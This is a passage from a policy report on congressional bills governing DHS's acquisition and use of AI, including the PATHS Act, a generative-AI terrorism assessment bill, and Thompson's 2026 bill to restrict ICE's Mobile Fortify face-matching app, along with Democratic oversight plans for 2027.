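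The committee approved the amended bill on July 31, 2024, by eight votes to three. The three Republicans present voted no, and the other four recorded their opposition by proxy. Tillis, the bill's Republican cosponsor, did not sit on the committee. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over five years, of which $77 million was for two optional purchasing programs and $9 million was for the new policies and reports.

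OMB's April 2025 policy now requires some of the same testing, training and monitoring as the bill would have. The main effect of the bill's lapse is that these duties are not in statute, so an administration can change them without Congress.

### Faster contracts and better-trained staff

The *Producing Advanced Technologies for Homeland Security (PATHS) Act* (2024) would have given DHS three more years of authority to make "other transactions", agreements that let it fund research and prototypes without following the usual federal purchasing rules. That authority was due to expire on September 30, 2024. The House passed the bill a week earlier, but the Senate took no action after receiving it, according to The Lobby News' *PATHS Act*.

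The bill set two conditions. DHS would have to notify four congressional committees within 72 hours of using or extending the authority for AI, and offer to brief them on its reasons. It would also have to publish contract awards above $1 million, instead of only those above $4 million. The notice would come after DHS had made the agreement, so it would not give Congress a veto, but members would learn of an AI prototype within days, perhaps long before it appeared in the yearly inventory.

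Guest reintroduced the bill in February 2025, this time with Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat. The House passed it by voice vote on March 10, the same day it passed the border technology bill. Guest's bill would extend the authority through fiscal 2028 and went to the Senate homeland security committee two days after the House vote, according to congress.wiki's *PATHS Act* (2025).

The PREPARED and PATHS bills would have worked well together. PREPARED's definition of buying AI explicitly included other transactions, so its safeguards would have applied to these flexible agreements too. Under PATHS alone, Congress would have heard about an AI deal quickly, but the bill set no standard for testing the product.

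Two bills would have expanded AI training for federal employees. Peters and Braun's S. 1564 would have had the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, create AI training for federal managers and supervisors. Mace's H.R. 4503 would have extended a 2022 law on AI training for purchasing staff to managers and to employees who work with data and technology. Both bills cleared committee in 2023. They would have applied to DHS along with other agencies, but neither contained rules for any particular system.

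### Bills about other people's AI

Some bills with "AI" in their titles concern only the use of AI by people outside DHS. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require DHS to assess regularly how terrorists use AI that produces text, images, video or other content. The department would also have to review and share related information from fusion centers, where state, local and federal authorities pool intelligence. Other federal agencies would have to send DHS what they know.

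The House Homeland Security Committee approved the bill 21–0 in September 2025, and the House passed it by voice vote that November. It was still in the Senate homeland security committee in mid-2026, according to CongressDocket's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*. The unanimous committee vote is little evidence that members agree about DHS's own use of AI, since members who support studying terrorists' use of chatbots may still disagree about whether ICE should scan faces on the street.

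### From airport checkpoints to Mobile Fortify

The main attempt in 2023 to take an AI tool away from DHS was the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which Senators Merkley and Kennedy introduced in November. It would have stopped TSA from using facial recognition at airports unless Congress expressly authorized it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed there. The two senators introduced a revised version in May 2025.

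By then the debate was shifting from airport checkpoints to street stops. Hysen had stressed that airline passengers can decline face matching and show an ID instead, but a person stopped by an immigration officer is in a much weaker position. With Mobile Fortify, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone's face or fingerprints. The app then searches CBP systems, including the Traveler Verification Service, for the person's identity and immigration or citizenship status, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition*.

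Matching faces is also harder on the street than at an airport. For a departing flight, CBP can compare a traveler with photographs of the passengers it expects. An officer on the street has no passenger list, so the software may have to search a much larger set of faces, which makes it more likely to pick someone who only looks similar.

ICE used the app in the field while it was still in beta testing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify fact sheet*. Until December 2025, CBP offered a separate app, Mobile Identify, to state and local police who worked with ICE.

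Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and other senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using Mobile Fortify. MeriTalk's *New House Proposal Targets ICE Use of Mobile Biometrics* reported that lawmakers pressed ICE for details of the technology in two letters before Thompson introduced his bill.

DHS has defended the app as lawful and said that it uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited CBP data. With a higher threshold, two faces must look more alike to count as a match, so the software makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Knowing that the threshold is high is not enough to determine how often the app is wrong in practice.

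Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE claimed that a match from an "unproven app" could be enough evidence to detain someone for possible deportation. Acting on a match alone would be hard to reconcile with the "sole basis" rule in DHS's January 2025 directive, or with Hysen's assurance that AI was only "decision support".

On January 15, 2026, Thompson and five other Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* (2026). It would give the secretary of homeland security 30 days to issue standards that:

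- prohibit the use of Mobile Fortify, Mobile Identify and any successors, except to identify people at ports of entry;
- prohibit sharing the apps with other federal, state, local, tribal or territorial agencies;
- require DHS to remove the apps from its own systems except as needed at ports of entry, and remotely disable copies on outside devices;
- require the immediate destruction of US citizens' images and fingerprints that the apps had already captured, and destruction within 12 hours of any later captured at ports of entry.

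Thompson's bill sets a much stronger limit than PREPARED. It would forbid ICE from using a face-matching app in the field even if the app were highly accurate, while PREPARED would have allowed that use if ICE completed the required steps. Thompson's approach makes sense for someone who objects to officers identifying people on the street at all. Published test results and a rule against detaining people based on a match alone might be enough for someone mainly worried about false matches.

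The bill also has gaps. Its deletion rules protect only citizens, so DHS could keep photographs of lawful permanent residents. The ban covers only two named apps and their "successor applications", so ICE could argue that it doesn't apply to face matching through a body camera or an unrelated company's app. A ban on face matching itself would be harder to avoid.

Biometric Update expected Republicans to oppose the bill and doubted that it would leave committee. As of May 2026, the bill had not moved since its introduction, according to congress.wiki's *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*.

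### The end of the 119th Congress and plans for 2027

As of December 2026, none of these bills is known to have become law. The border technology, PATHS and terrorism bills have each passed the House and, unless the Senate amends them, need only its approval and the president's signature. They will lapse if they are still unfinished when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, which would be the second time for the border technology and PATHS bills.

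Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so they will control committee agendas and subpoenas from January. Thompson is running to chair the House Homeland Security Committee. He has said House Democrats will investigate how the Trump administration has used DHS (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny*).

AI is not prominent in Democrats' announced plans. According to Gibson (2026), *Dems put Noem on notice*, Thompson's priorities include deaths in DHS custody and during arrests, alleged corruption, and spending. Party leaders in both chambers also want to examine the cost of expanding ICE detention, officers' use of force, and whether ICE cut training during its hiring spree. Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) adds staffing cuts at CISA to the list.

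Some of these inquiries could still examine the department's use of AI. Investigators looking into an arrest could ask whether Mobile Fortify identified the person, and a review of ICE's spending could cover the contracts for ELITE, its tool for finding deportation targets. A committee could also subpoena Mobile Fortify's test results, which would do more than further letters to settle the dispute over its accuracy.

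Changing the law will be harder. Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that she planned to introduce a bill to overhaul DHS by 2027 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Top House cyber lawmaker plans to introduce DHS overhaul bill*). President Trump could veto that bill or a new version of Thompson's.

Control of the budget may not give Democrats much leverage either, because the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, has already given DHS a great deal of money. In *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?*, Terpstra (2026) described subpoenas as the party's strongest tool but said that funding and the White House limit its reach.

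Subpoenas can also meet resistance. Thompson wrote that two White House officials, Tom Homan and Stephen Miller, had declined to appear at a hearing in spring 2026 and would have to appear under a Democratic majority. When Ramirez told them and several current and former DHS officials to clear their schedules, the department's general counsel, James Percival, replied that DHS was "well prepared to deal with this nonsense."
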